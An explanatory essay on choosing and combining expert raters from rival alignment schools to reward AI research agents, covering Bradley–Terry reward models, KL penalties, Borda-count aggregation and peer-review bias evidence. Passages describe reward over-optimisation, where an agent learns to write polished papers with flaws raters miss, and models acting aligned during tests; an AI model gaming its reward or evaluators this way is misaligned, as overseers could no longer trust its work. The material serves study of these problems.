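# Choosing and combining raters from rival schools of alignment research

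## How AI-produced alignment research is rated and rewarded

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and keep pursuing them as the systems grow more capable than the people who oversee them. It produces training methods, tests, proofs and many arguments. AI systems now do some of this work. Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that during 2025 the model Claude took over almost all the code-writing in alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, along with most of the reading of model transcripts. In two other 2026 studies, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* and Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, AI agents worked on alignment problems for which researchers had a numerical score.

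To train a better research agent (an AI system that produces research), a developer needs some way to recognise good research when the agent produces it. Where no test supplies a score, experts can rate the agent's work, and the developer can turn their ratings into a reward. But alignment experts disagree substantially about what good alignment research is. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) reports that, in his experience, some people think conceptual research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. Training on the first group's ratings would produce a different agent from training on the second's, so the choice of raters and of the rule for combining their ratings affects what research the agent produces.

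### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The choice of raters matters more when more of the work needs them. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A proof checker or a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule) can determine whether the agent succeeded. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ.

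A task with fuzzy criteria can still be easy to judge. People are very good at recognising pictures of buses, though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture one of a bus. The worrying cases are those Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. Physics recovered because experiments kept correcting it. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes in the same way, since an over-optimistic verdict on a dangerous system could lead a developer to deploy it before anyone finds the error.

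Alignment also has more fuzzy tasks than ordinary AI development. Engineers can make a model more capable by training it, running a benchmark, changing something and repeating, but alignment researchers cannot put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. They rely instead on proxies such as honesty tests, probes of a network's internal activity, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. It takes judgement to decide how much any of these proxies reveals about the system that a company will deploy.

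Even tasks that seem well defined require judgement. In automated red teaming, one AI agent tries to provoke another AI system into bad behaviour, and the output is a count of failures. But the agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenarios and how to interpret ambiguous transcripts. Bowkis and colleagues expect humans to make the most important judgements early on, such as setting targets and deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. Later, they expect agents to propose whole new lines of research along with the metrics for them. Ratings matter most at that stage, when humans would act more like a funding body reviewing what its grants have produced.

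Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, cuts the field differently, by what the work is for:

- Empirical research designs and runs experiments, taking as given some notion of what to aim for.
- Conceptual research tries to improve the understanding of that aim and of how to reach or measure it.
- Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

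Conceptual research needs raters most because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress. Empirical research needs them less, but it still needs them. Carlsmith points out that scientists ask whether an experiment was well conducted and how to interpret it. These questions can't be answered with a metric, but further experiments can at least help to settle them. Direct work falls in between, because an automated audit can score the finished system, but someone then has to judge whether the audit measures the right thing. That judgement belongs with conceptual research, where Cotton-Barratt deliberately includes the design of benchmarks and metrics. This matters for any estimate of how much expert judgement automation can avoid, because a metric saves raters work only after someone has made a fuzzy decision to trust it.

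Leike is more hopeful that most of the work can be judged with numerical measures. He lists several areas where researchers have already made progress measurable, including automated audits of the models that companies release. He thinks they could write a scoring rubric for other areas and refine it until agents find it hard to cheat. He also says that decisions resting on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. That may well be true, but time is a poor measure of a decision's importance, because a researcher can choose a direction in an afternoon and spend six months following it. Leike also grants that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite devoting a good part of that year's oversight research to them.

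### From ratings to training

A rater is an expert whose scores or comparisons of research outputs serve as training data. The closest example of collecting such ratings in alignment research is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which is a benchmark rather than a training set. Ten safety researchers judged 135 research proposals that an AI system had written in answer to 45 prompts, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They saw three proposals at a time, scored each from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

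Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion. All ten did empirical safety research, so they disagreed this much even without raters from rival schools.

Suppose a developer has collected comparisons of this kind. The usual next step is to assume that every research output has a hidden score, r, and that a higher score makes an output more likely to win a comparison. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical formula for paired comparisons, makes the assumption exact:

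P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, each wins half the time. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change these chances.

The developer then trains a reward model, a neural network that takes in the text of a research output and returns an estimate of r. Training starts from a loss, a number that is large when the network's scores fit the ratings badly. For a single comparison it is

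loss = −log P(preferred output beats rejected output)

The loss is about 0.13 if the network scores the preferred paper 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all comparisons. The formula doesn't record who made each comparison, so a developer who fits a single reward model to everyone's ratings gets a pooled reward.

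Reward models that predict experts' ratings are useful because experts may manage only a few hundred or a few thousand ratings, while an agent in training may need scores for far more papers, nearly all of which no human will read. Researchers have built such models for science in general. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes one that applies the Bradley–Terry formula to people's preferences between hypotheses, with a separate score for each dimension of quality. *TIGER* (2026) describes reward models for individual researchers, each trained on ideas written for 320 research requests. Experts' preferences in alignment research seem harder to predict. When Baig and colleagues tested leading AI models on 92 pairs chosen for clear preferences, the best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the experts' favourite 60% of the time, against an estimated 77%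 for human researchers. Those models had no special training on the ratings, so a reward model built for the task might do better.

Once the developer has a reward model, it can train the research agent. The agent writes papers or proposals, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out this whole process outside alignment. They used citations as the sign of community approval, trained a judge on them, and used that judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The ideas had higher predicted impact than those of strong baseline models, though that does not mean they were right.

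Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model is most trustworthy on outputs like those the raters saw. The agent's training objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(agent, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In the best solution, the agent's probability of writing each output is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, even modest differences in reward can therefore substantially change what the agent writes.

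In an invented example, a starting model writes a sound but plain paper 99% of the time and a polished paper with a flaw that the raters miss 1% of the time. The reward model gives the plain paper 0 and the polished one 5. The optimal trained model writes the flawed paper 2.7% of the time if β is 5, 60% if β is 1, and 99.6% if β is 0.5. As β falls, the average reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure falls. Training against a reward model to the point where this happens is called over-optimisation.

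The reward can be wrong for two reasons. The reward model may predict the raters badly, in which case more ratings should help. Or it may predict them perfectly but the raters may be wrong, as in the example, and then more ratings from the same people only repeat the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues are chiefly worried about the second problem. They argue that training on human approval concentrates an agent's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agent has no intent to deceive. They conclude that human feedback alone is not enough for hard-to-supervise tasks. One of their alternatives is to break such a task into easier pieces, but they expect experts to disagree about some of the pieces as well, so raters are likely to be needed for some time.

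### The main schools

A school is a group of researchers who share assumptions about what the alignment problem is and what counts as progress on it. No official list of schools exists. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* is the closest to a current one. For it, Arb Research sorted about 800 links into dozens of research agendas. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly capture legible work, meaning work on problems that someone can already write a paper about. Their categories are narrower than schools, but four broad groups are easy to pick out.

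The largest school studies models empirically, by training them, provoking them and measuring how they behave. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 full-time staff at AI companies work, "in some sense", on the everyday version of this, nudging models toward better outputs. The school also includes much of the work on evaluations and on "control", which means designing safeguards that would work even if a model were trying to get round them. For these researchers, progress is a measured change in what a model does. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, makes their standing complaint about theorists, arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, hacks and intuition, so alignment will probably come the same way.

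Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. They think behavioural tests will stop working. Hubinger (2025) argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that a more capable model can do a better job of acting aligned during a test, but that it is much less clear it can do a better job of not thinking about the test. Evidence from inside the model may therefore remain reliable when evidence from behaviour does not. Interpretability researchers also disagree among themselves. Some want a complete account of how a network computes what it does, while others, described in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), prefer lightweight tools that help with a concrete safety problem now.

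A third group works on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems smarter than they are. In debate, one of its methods, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, which should work if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, another method, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that between 2 and 20 people work on it full time. Oversight researchers attribute today's successes to an unusually easy period. As Hubinger notes, people can still read what current models produce and tell if something is wrong. Once they cannot, they lose the ground truth that other alignment work relies on.

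Theorists want to know what agency, optimisation and alignment are before they trust any method for producing them. For them, a definition or a theorem can be progress even if it improves no existing model. They suspect that what the other schools learn about present-day systems will not carry over to later ones. In one small agenda in the *Shallow review*, the objection to interpretability is that probes and similar tools assume that AI runs as linear algebra on graphics chips, and would not transfer to a different kind of hardware. A commenter on Hubinger's essay more harshly compares today's optimists to alchemists, who were also confident and also had nobody with the authority to tell them they were wrong.

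Much of this disagreement comes from how hard people expect alignment to be. Hubinger reproduces a graph by Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, with a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to solving the P versus NP problem in mathematics. Hubinger says alignment belongs at the easy end if it requires only training away faults that people can easily detect. He thinks the Apollo level is still very possible and is somewhat sceptical of anything as hard as P versus NP. Another commenter puts the difficulty lower, because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. These beliefs would probably affect ratings. Someone who expects alignment to be about as hard as building a steam engine has good reason to value a paper whose method lowers a measured failure rate,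 while someone who expects it to be as hard as P versus NP may consider the same paper irrelevant.

But two raters who choose the same point on the graph could still want different research, because readers disagree about what the graph measures. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) argues that even steam-engine difficulty could prove fatal. In the comments on that essay, one reader takes the scale to show the total effort required. Others take the easy end to mean a world where current methods keep working, or one where nobody has to get alignment right on the first try.

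The schools also overlap. Hubinger's list of priorities includes interpretability, model organisms and scalable oversight, and most weak-to-strong work consists of experiments. A rater's declared school therefore only roughly predicts how they will rate a given paper, and sometimes predicts it badly.

### An invented pool of ten raters

Different ways of combining ratings are easiest to compare on an example small enough to work out by hand. This example uses ten invented raters: five from the empirical school, three from interpretability and two from theory. These proportions are not an estimate of the real field, and scalable oversight is left out only to keep the arithmetic simple.

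The ten raters read four papers, which are also invented. The benchmark experiment tests a training method and finds that it lowers a model's rate of deception on a public benchmark. The circuit study traces a behaviour to particular components of a network. The theorem about agency proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent will resist changes to its goals. The mixed paper has a modest experiment, some analysis of a model's internals and a short formal argument.

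| School | Raters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 5 | Benchmark | Mixed | Circuit | Theorem |
| Interpretability | 3 | Circuit | Mixed | Benchmark | Theorem |
| Theory | 2 | Theorem | Mixed | Circuit | Benchmark |

Every rater compares every pair of papers. Four papers make six pairs, so the pool of ten raters produces 60 comparisons. Members of the same school always agree and never misread a paper. Baig and colleagues found much less consistency among real researchers.

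## Choosing the raters as choosing a research agenda

In the example pool, the benchmark experiment and the circuit study tie. The five empirical raters prefer the experiment, while the three interpretability researchers and two theorists prefer the circuit study. If an empirical researcher replaces one of the interpretability researchers, the experiment wins 6 to 4. If an interpretability researcher instead replaces one of the empirical raters, the circuit study wins 6 to 4. Changing one rater, with the same two papers, would therefore change which kind of paper an agent trained on the ratings learns to write.

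The claim that choosing raters means choosing a research agenda generalises from cases like this one. It needs four premises:

1. A rater's school affects the ratings they give.
2. A reward model reproduces the tastes of its rater pool.
3. Training an agent against that reward model amplifies those tastes.
4. No later check corrects the result.

The example assumes that a rater's school affects their ratings. The alignment ratings that Baig and colleagues collected cannot test this assumption, because all ten raters did empirical work. The best evidence comes from human peer review in other fields.

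### Evidence from human peer review

Travis and Collins (1991) watched committees award research grants in Britain. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) retells one episode, in which a committee member asked for more reports on a physics proposal because its referees all "belonged to a mutual admiration society". Travis and Collins called it cognitive particularism when reviewers favour work that shares their way of thinking, whether or not they know its author. They thought it affected the direction of science more than ordinary cronyism does.

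Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested for such favouritism. He sent 75 referees from a behaviourist psychology journal an invented study of whether rewarding children for an activity spoils their interest in it, a question then in dispute between behaviourists and their critics. Every referee saw the same introduction and methods, but some saw results that supported behaviourism, while others saw results that counted against it because Mahoney had swapped the data of two groups of children.

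On a scale from 0 to 6, referees gave the methods an average of 4.2 when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they did not. The average recommendation was 3.2 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Mahoney had also accidentally left a mistake in the text, which described dividing eight children into groups of three. Of the referees who saw welcome results, 25% pointed this out, compared with 71% of those who saw unwelcome ones.

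The samples were small, with about 13 referees for each of five versions, and Mahoney had no referees from the opposing school for comparison. A preference for positive findings does not easily explain his result, because his unwelcome version also reported a clear effect, in the opposite direction. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial of that preference, in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals found more errors in a paper when its main finding was "no difference".

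Teplitskiy and colleagues studied ordinary peer review of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, which asks reviewers to judge only the validity of the science, not its importance. As a rough measure of intellectual closeness, they counted the steps between reviewer and author in the co-authorship network, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Among reviewers of the same manuscript, scores were about 0.11 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer to the authors.

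Reviewers two steps away from a paper's authors in the co-authorship network scored it about 0.09 points higher than reviewers further off. Friendship could explain why co-authors favour each other, but it explains this gap less well, since neither group of reviewers has much to gain. Teplitskiy and colleagues think it more likely that people close in the network share views about which methods produce sound results. They can't rule out favouritism, because reviewers could see the authors' names. The effect was also small, with closeness explaining less than 1% of the variation in the scores a given manuscript received. Reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance.

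Closeness also has benefits. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) studied almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of working scientists score proposals. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Because good applicants get more citations, Li compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Each additional permanent member who was close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%. Li quotes one NIH reviewer's blunt view that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

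But the close reviewers were also better at telling which applications in their area would lead to highly cited work. Li (2017) concluded in the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, that the benefits of expertise slightly outweigh the harm from bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. A developer who hired only neutral outsiders to rate alignment research might therefore get ratings that were less biased but also less informed.

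*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) summarises a blinded experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2016) that found the opposite bias. Reviewers were harsher on proposals that were intellectually closer to their own work. Both findings could be right, because someone who knows a topic well can see more of a proposal's faults and still think the topic matters more than its rivals. Hiding the authors' names may also have removed some favouritism present in the other studies.

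The evidence supports the premise that a paper's score depends partly on how the rater's own work relates to it, but not the idea that raters always favour their own school. The effect could well be larger in alignment than at *PLOS ONE*, because alignment schools disagree about which problems are worth working on, and *PLOS ONE* told its reviewers to ignore that question.

### How a reward model learns its raters' tastes

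A bias that explains less than 1% of the variation in scores does little harm to any single paper, because the luck of drawing a strict or lenient reviewer matters far more. But a reward model learns from hundreds or thousands of ratings, enough for the luck to average out and leave any shared bias behind. First-round scores in Teplitskiy and colleagues' data had a standard deviation of 0.86. The average of 400 independent scores with that spread would have a random error of about 0.04, so a consistent tilt of 0.11 would be easy to detect, and a reward model could learn it. In a mixed pool, some of the tilts would cancel.

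Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether a cheap grader can learn an expert's judgement of alignment research. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to read a proposal for an alignment project and write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert, critiquing each plan and scoring it out of 100. Most of the rewards came from the cheap grader, which was also based on Haiku.

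In the most successful version, Opus first critiqued and scored a few thousand plans, and the cheap grader trained on the results. The agent then trained against the cheap grader for 250 steps. By then the agent was writing plans unlike those the grader had learned from, so Opus graded a new batch, the grader trained on those, and the agent resumed training.

To measure success, Ye and Benton first trained an agent directly on Opus's scores. This raised the agent's average score by 18 points but took on the order of 100,000 expert grades. They then measured what fraction of that gain the methods using fewer expert grades achieved. They call this fraction the performance gap recovered.

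| How the cheap grader learned from Opus | Gap recovered | Expert grades needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (it used the same grading prompt) | 39% | Only enough to decide when to stop |
| From a written rubric in its prompt | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| By training on Opus's critiques and scores | 100% | 10 times fewer |

The last row is good evidence that a reward model can reproduce one expert's taste closely enough to train on. In a parallel experiment on short stories, a grader that learned only from the numerical scores became unreliable within 200 training steps, while one that learned from the full critiques held up much better, which suggests that the expert's reasons matter too. But Opus is a single, fairly consistent grader, and a pool of humans from rival schools would be harder to imitate. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

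### The agenda inside Ye and Benton's experiment

Ye and Benton wanted to save experts' time and did not need to decide what alignment research in general should look like, but they still had to decide what the agent would work on and what would count as doing it well.

The roughly 300 training proposals came from earlier rounds of MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and all of them were empirical. An agent trained on them never practises trying to define agency or prove a theorem about it, so it can't be rewarded for doing this well, whoever the raters are.

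The grading prompt narrowed the task further by requiring plans that left no design decisions open and that a full-time researcher could finish in about a week, on a budget of $30,000 a month. Ye and Benton defined the best plan as the one that gains the most information towards the proposal's goals per unit of time. Even without the one-week limit, this ratio would favour quick results. A plan that yields 10 units of information in one week beats one that yields 100 units in twelve weeks, because the second averages only 8.3 a week. The ratio is a sensible way to choose a first experiment, but as a standard for all alignment research it would count against most theory and against any interpretability project that needs months of tool-building before it finds anything.

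Ye and Benton also told Opus, the only grader, to draw on its expertise in empirical alignment research, and to give 50 to a plan that a median alignment researcher might write and 100 to one worthy of a world-class researcher. A theorist and an empirical researcher would probably name different people as world-class, so Opus had to use its own judgment. Developers choose a research agenda through the proposals and the prompt as well as the raters, so a developer who replaced Opus with a balanced pool of humans could still end up with an empirical agenda.

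### A signal from the whole community

A developer might try to avoid choosing raters by learning from an entire field. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes a judge trained on 720,341 pairs of papers, where each pair came from the same field and period and one paper had many more citations. Training raised the larger of its two main models from 69.7% to 82.7% accuracy at picking the more cited paper. The same judge also improved from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which of two submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had received higher review scores. It had apparently learned something that both citing authors and reviewers value.

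When citations are used to compare papers, the raters are everyone who writes papers, with more weight for those who cite more. A school of 500 people makes many more citations than a school of 20, and if its members mostly cite each other, its papers will tend to win the comparisons. Matching papers by field does not remove this advantage when the rival schools publish in the same field, as alignment researchers often do. Using citations would protect a developer from the quirks of ten hand-picked raters, but it would favour whichever school is already large.

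### How training magnifies a small majority

Return to the pool in which six raters prefer the benchmark experiment and four prefer the circuit study. Fitted to those two papers alone, the Bradley–Terry model gives the experiment a lead of log(6/4), or about 0.41 points. Suppose the starting model writes both kinds of paper equally often. After training, the odds that the agent writes a benchmark experiment are

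(6/4)^(1/β)

If the drift penalty β is 1, the agent writes benchmark experiments 60% of the time, the same as the share of raters who prefer them. This rises to 88% if β is 0.2 and 98% if β is 0.1, so a low enough β turns a narrow majority among the raters into near-unanimity in the research. With more than two papers, the scores also depend on the Borda count, a voting rule implicit in the fitting method, but a low β exaggerates differences in those scores too.

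Amplification therefore depends on how hard the developer trains. Developers train fairly hard because that is how they get large improvements. When Ye and Benton trained for too long on the expert's own scores, they ran into mode collapse, where outputs lose their variety, and had to cut training short.

The raters may account for only part of an agent's final behaviour. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, a model trained against the citation judge beat its starting version in 81.5% of comparisons on familiar material. The same model trained against an ordinary language model, not specially trained on citations, still won 73.0%. The community's signal added 8.5 points, and most of the improvement was available without it. If alignment is similar, an agent would get much of its taste from the general-purpose model its developer started with.

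### Whether later checks would correct the result

Once the ratings have tilted an agent towards one school, experiments might expose only part of the mistake. Each of Ye and Benton's plans should take about a week to carry out, so a developer could run a sample and see which were informative. This would catch plans that don't achieve their aims, but it would not reveal that a different agenda would have been more useful, because nobody runs the studies that the agent never proposed.

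The checks in existing experiments are weaker than that. Opus both trained Ye and Benton's agent and measured its improvement, so a blind spot in Opus's taste would not have lowered the final result. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, three AI models judged which ideas were better, and nobody carried the ideas out. Human reviewers would help only if they came from outside the school that supplied the ratings. Mahoney warned that referees could agree perfectly just by sharing biases.

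A developer who does find a problem can retrain. Ye and Benton found it difficult to repair an agent that had already over-optimised, but in the story-writing experiment they could start again from the untrained model with an improved grader and recover the full gain. Later checks can also correct bad work within an agenda, so the fourth premise is too strong as it stands. The argument needs only the weaker claim that no later check compares one agenda with another.

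### Pools that nobody chose

This section has so far assumed that the developer picks the raters deliberately. The pool would more often depend on who was easy to recruit. Ye was in the Anthropic Fellows Program and Benton works at Anthropic, and some of the proposals they used came from that programme. This isn't improper, since researchers use the material they can get. But a company that recruits raters internally will get them from the schools it already employs, which at the AI companies means mostly empirical researchers.

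Selecting for expertise doesn't solve this. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that an editor who chooses reviewers on expertise alone will tend to draw them from large schools. The bias they found also extended beyond direct co-authors, so excluding people with close personal ties doesn't solve the problem either.

Raters also need time. Mahoney gave his referees 45 days, and of the 67 reviews he eventually received, only 46% arrived by the deadline. The punctual referees were slightly harsher than the late ones, though the difference may have been due to chance. A developer who had to start training at the deadline would have used fewer than half of the ratings without deciding to exclude the rest.

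Some work also takes longer to grade, and a pooled reward gives equal weight to each comparison, not each person, so raters who work more slowly have less influence. Suppose each member of the example pool volunteers 20 hours and mostly rates papers of the kind they know. Comparing two papers takes an empirical rater one hour, an interpretability researcher two hours and a theorist, who has to check proofs, five hours. The five empirical raters produce 100 comparisons, the three interpretability researchers 30 and the two theorists 8. Theorists are 20% of the pool but supply only 6% of the data, while empirical raters are 50% of the pool and supply 72%. Paying by the comparison would make this worse. A developer who noticed the problem could fix it by giving each rater equal weight.

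### If competent experts agree anyway

The choice of raters would matter much less if good researchers from different schools mostly agreed on which work is good, because almost any competent pool would then train much the same agent. A careful theorist, for example, can presumably tell a well-controlled experiment from a sloppy one.

There is evidence for this view, and some standards of good work do seem to be widely shared. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that another AI model had extracted from published papers. Human experts in machine learning preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals, and approved 84% of the rubrics. The citation judge also improved in fields it had not trained on. A version trained only on computer science papers rose from 64.4% to 70.9%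 accuracy in physics.

But Goel and colleagues gave the model its research goals in advance and deliberately left judgements of novelty and value to human researchers. Their experts agreed about how to pursue a goal, whereas alignment schools disagree mainly about which goals to pursue. The objection is therefore convincing for the quality of execution, but much less so for the choice of direction. The disagreement among Baig and colleagues' raters complicates both sides, because it suggests that individual taste may matter as much as school.

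Ye and Benton's mathematics suggests a direct test. They derived an approximation for how training on one evaluator's reward changes another evaluator's scores. Applied to two schools, it becomes

change in theorists' average score ≈ η × average of (theorists' score × empirical advantage)

The empirical advantage is the empirical raters' reward for an output minus their average reward for that prompt, and η is the size of the training step. The right-hand side is positive if theorists and empirical raters tend to like the same outputs, so training on the empirical raters' ratings also improves the agent by the theorists' standards, but every step makes it worse by those standards if the two groups tend to like opposite outputs.

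To find out, a developer could have raters from each school score the same outputs, with all names hidden, and compare agreement between schools with agreement within them. The prompts would have to let the agent choose its own aim, because a prompt that fixes the aim removes the main thing the schools disagree about. Ye and Benton needed on the order of 1,000 graded samples to measure such a correlation cleanly, several times as many as Baig and colleagues' raters judged. Ye and Benton also found that agreement between graders fell as training went on, and that their approximation overestimated the gains. For a convincing test, the developer would therefore also have to train one agent on each school's ratings and have each school rate both agents' work without knowing which was which. If the objection is right, theorists should rate the agent trained on empirical researchers' ratings about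 as highly as the one trained on their own.

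## The voting rule inside a pooled reward model, and its alternatives

A developer who has chosen a pool of raters still has to turn their disagreements into one reward. Fitting a pooled reward model does this with an implicit voting rule, even though nobody explicitly picks one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to mixed raters with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks options by their Borda count, which measures how often raters prefer an option to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the mathematics back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in a tournament.

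### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

The proof relies on the simplifying assumptions that raters compare every pair of papers equally often and that the reward model can give each paper any score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a paper wins when its score is d points higher than the other paper's is σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

1. Raise one paper's score by a tiny amount. The loss falls a little on every comparison the paper won and rises a little on every comparison it lost. Added up, the loss changes in proportion to the number of wins the model predicts for that paper minus the number it actually had.
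2. At the best fit, no small change reduces the loss, so this difference must be zero. For every paper y, with both sums running over the other papers z,

   sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum of (share of raters who prefer y to z)

3. Now count each paper as tying with itself, which adds one half to both sides. The left side becomes the number of wins predicted for a paper with score r(y) against the whole line-up, and every paper faces the same line-up. A higher score always means more predicted wins. Since predicted wins equal actual wins, the paper with more actual wins has the higher score.

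The right side is the Borda count, apart from a constant factor. In the example pool, each rater gives 3 points to their first-ranked paper, because they prefer it to three others, and 2, 1 and 0 points to the rest in order. The table shows the totals for the original pool and for two others with different shares of empirical, interpretability and theory raters.

| Empirical / interpretability / theory | Benchmark | Mixed | Circuit | Theorem |
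|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 3 / 2 | 18 | **20** | 16 | 6 |
| 7 / 2 / 1 | **23** | 20 | 14 | 3 |
| 2 / 1 / 7 | 7 | 20 | 12 | **21** |

The winner changes each time, although no school has changed its mind about any paper.

In the original pool, the mixed paper wins even though it is nobody's favourite. Halpern and colleagues describe this as typical of the Borda count, which favours options that most people find acceptable over options that some love and others reject. Critics complain that this rewards blandness. Whether that is a fault here depends on the paper, because a mixed paper might gain from combining methods or might do each of them badly.

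Training then exaggerates the result. The fitted scores in the original pool are about 1.6 for the mixed paper, 1.4 for the benchmark experiment, 1.2 for the circuit study and 0 for the theorem. If the agent starts out writing all four equally often and the drift penalty β is 0.1, it ends up writing the mixed paper about 90% of the time and almost never writes the theorem, even though a fifth of the raters ranked it first.

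### Strength of preference

A comparison records which paper a rater prefers but not by how much. Suppose eight raters value the benchmark experiment at 0.6 and the theorem at 0.5, while two theorists value the experiment at 0 and the theorem at 1. The experiment wins 8 to 2, but its average value is 0.48, against 0.60 for the theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a chatbot for college applicants stops mentioning grants for poor students because most of its users are rich and would slightly prefer to read about something else.

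They don't think a developer should always want the average, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the two methods rank the options in the same order if disagreement is spread around the average in the same way for every option. Rival schools probably don't meet this condition, since they disagree far more about some kinds of paper than others.

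If ten raters are indifferent between two papers, their comparisons will split about evenly. They will also split evenly if five raters strongly prefer one paper and five strongly prefer the other. With only one comparison from each rater, a developer can't tell these pools apart, even with a better fitting method. Several comparisons from each rater may be enough.

### Near-copies

The Borda count of a paper also depends on which other papers it is ranked against. Suppose the empirical school adds a near-copy of the benchmark experiment, perhaps the same method tried on another benchmark, and all ten raters rank it just below the original. With five papers, each rater's points run from 4 to 0. In the 5/3/2 pool, the benchmark experiment now beats the mixed paper by 28 points to 25, whereas without the copy the mixed paper won by 2. The copy added ten points to the original's score but only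 five to the mixed paper's, because only five raters ranked the mixed paper above the copy. A school that supplies many similar papers can therefore raise the reward of its best one.

The original gains because everyone thinks the copy is slightly worse. If the raters split evenly between the two, the mixed paper would stay ahead, 25 to 23. But near-copies can change the result even when nobody can tell them apart. In the 7/2/1 pool, the benchmark experiment beats the mixed paper by 23 to 20. If four near-copies of the circuit study are added, the mixed paper wins by 52 to 51, however the raters order the copies, because eight raters prefer the mixed paper to the circuit studies and only seven prefer the benchmark experiment to them.

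Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common in text from language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose giving less weight to options that resemble others. Their method represents each option as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. An option's weight is the fraction of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other option, so two near-copies share roughly the weight that one would have alone. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two options' weights.

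A test of the method used descriptions of Paris and had a language model play three types of rater, who cared about food, art or romance. Adding near-copies of descriptions changed the topic that the ordinary reward model scored highest from romance to art, but barely changed the weighted model's rewards.

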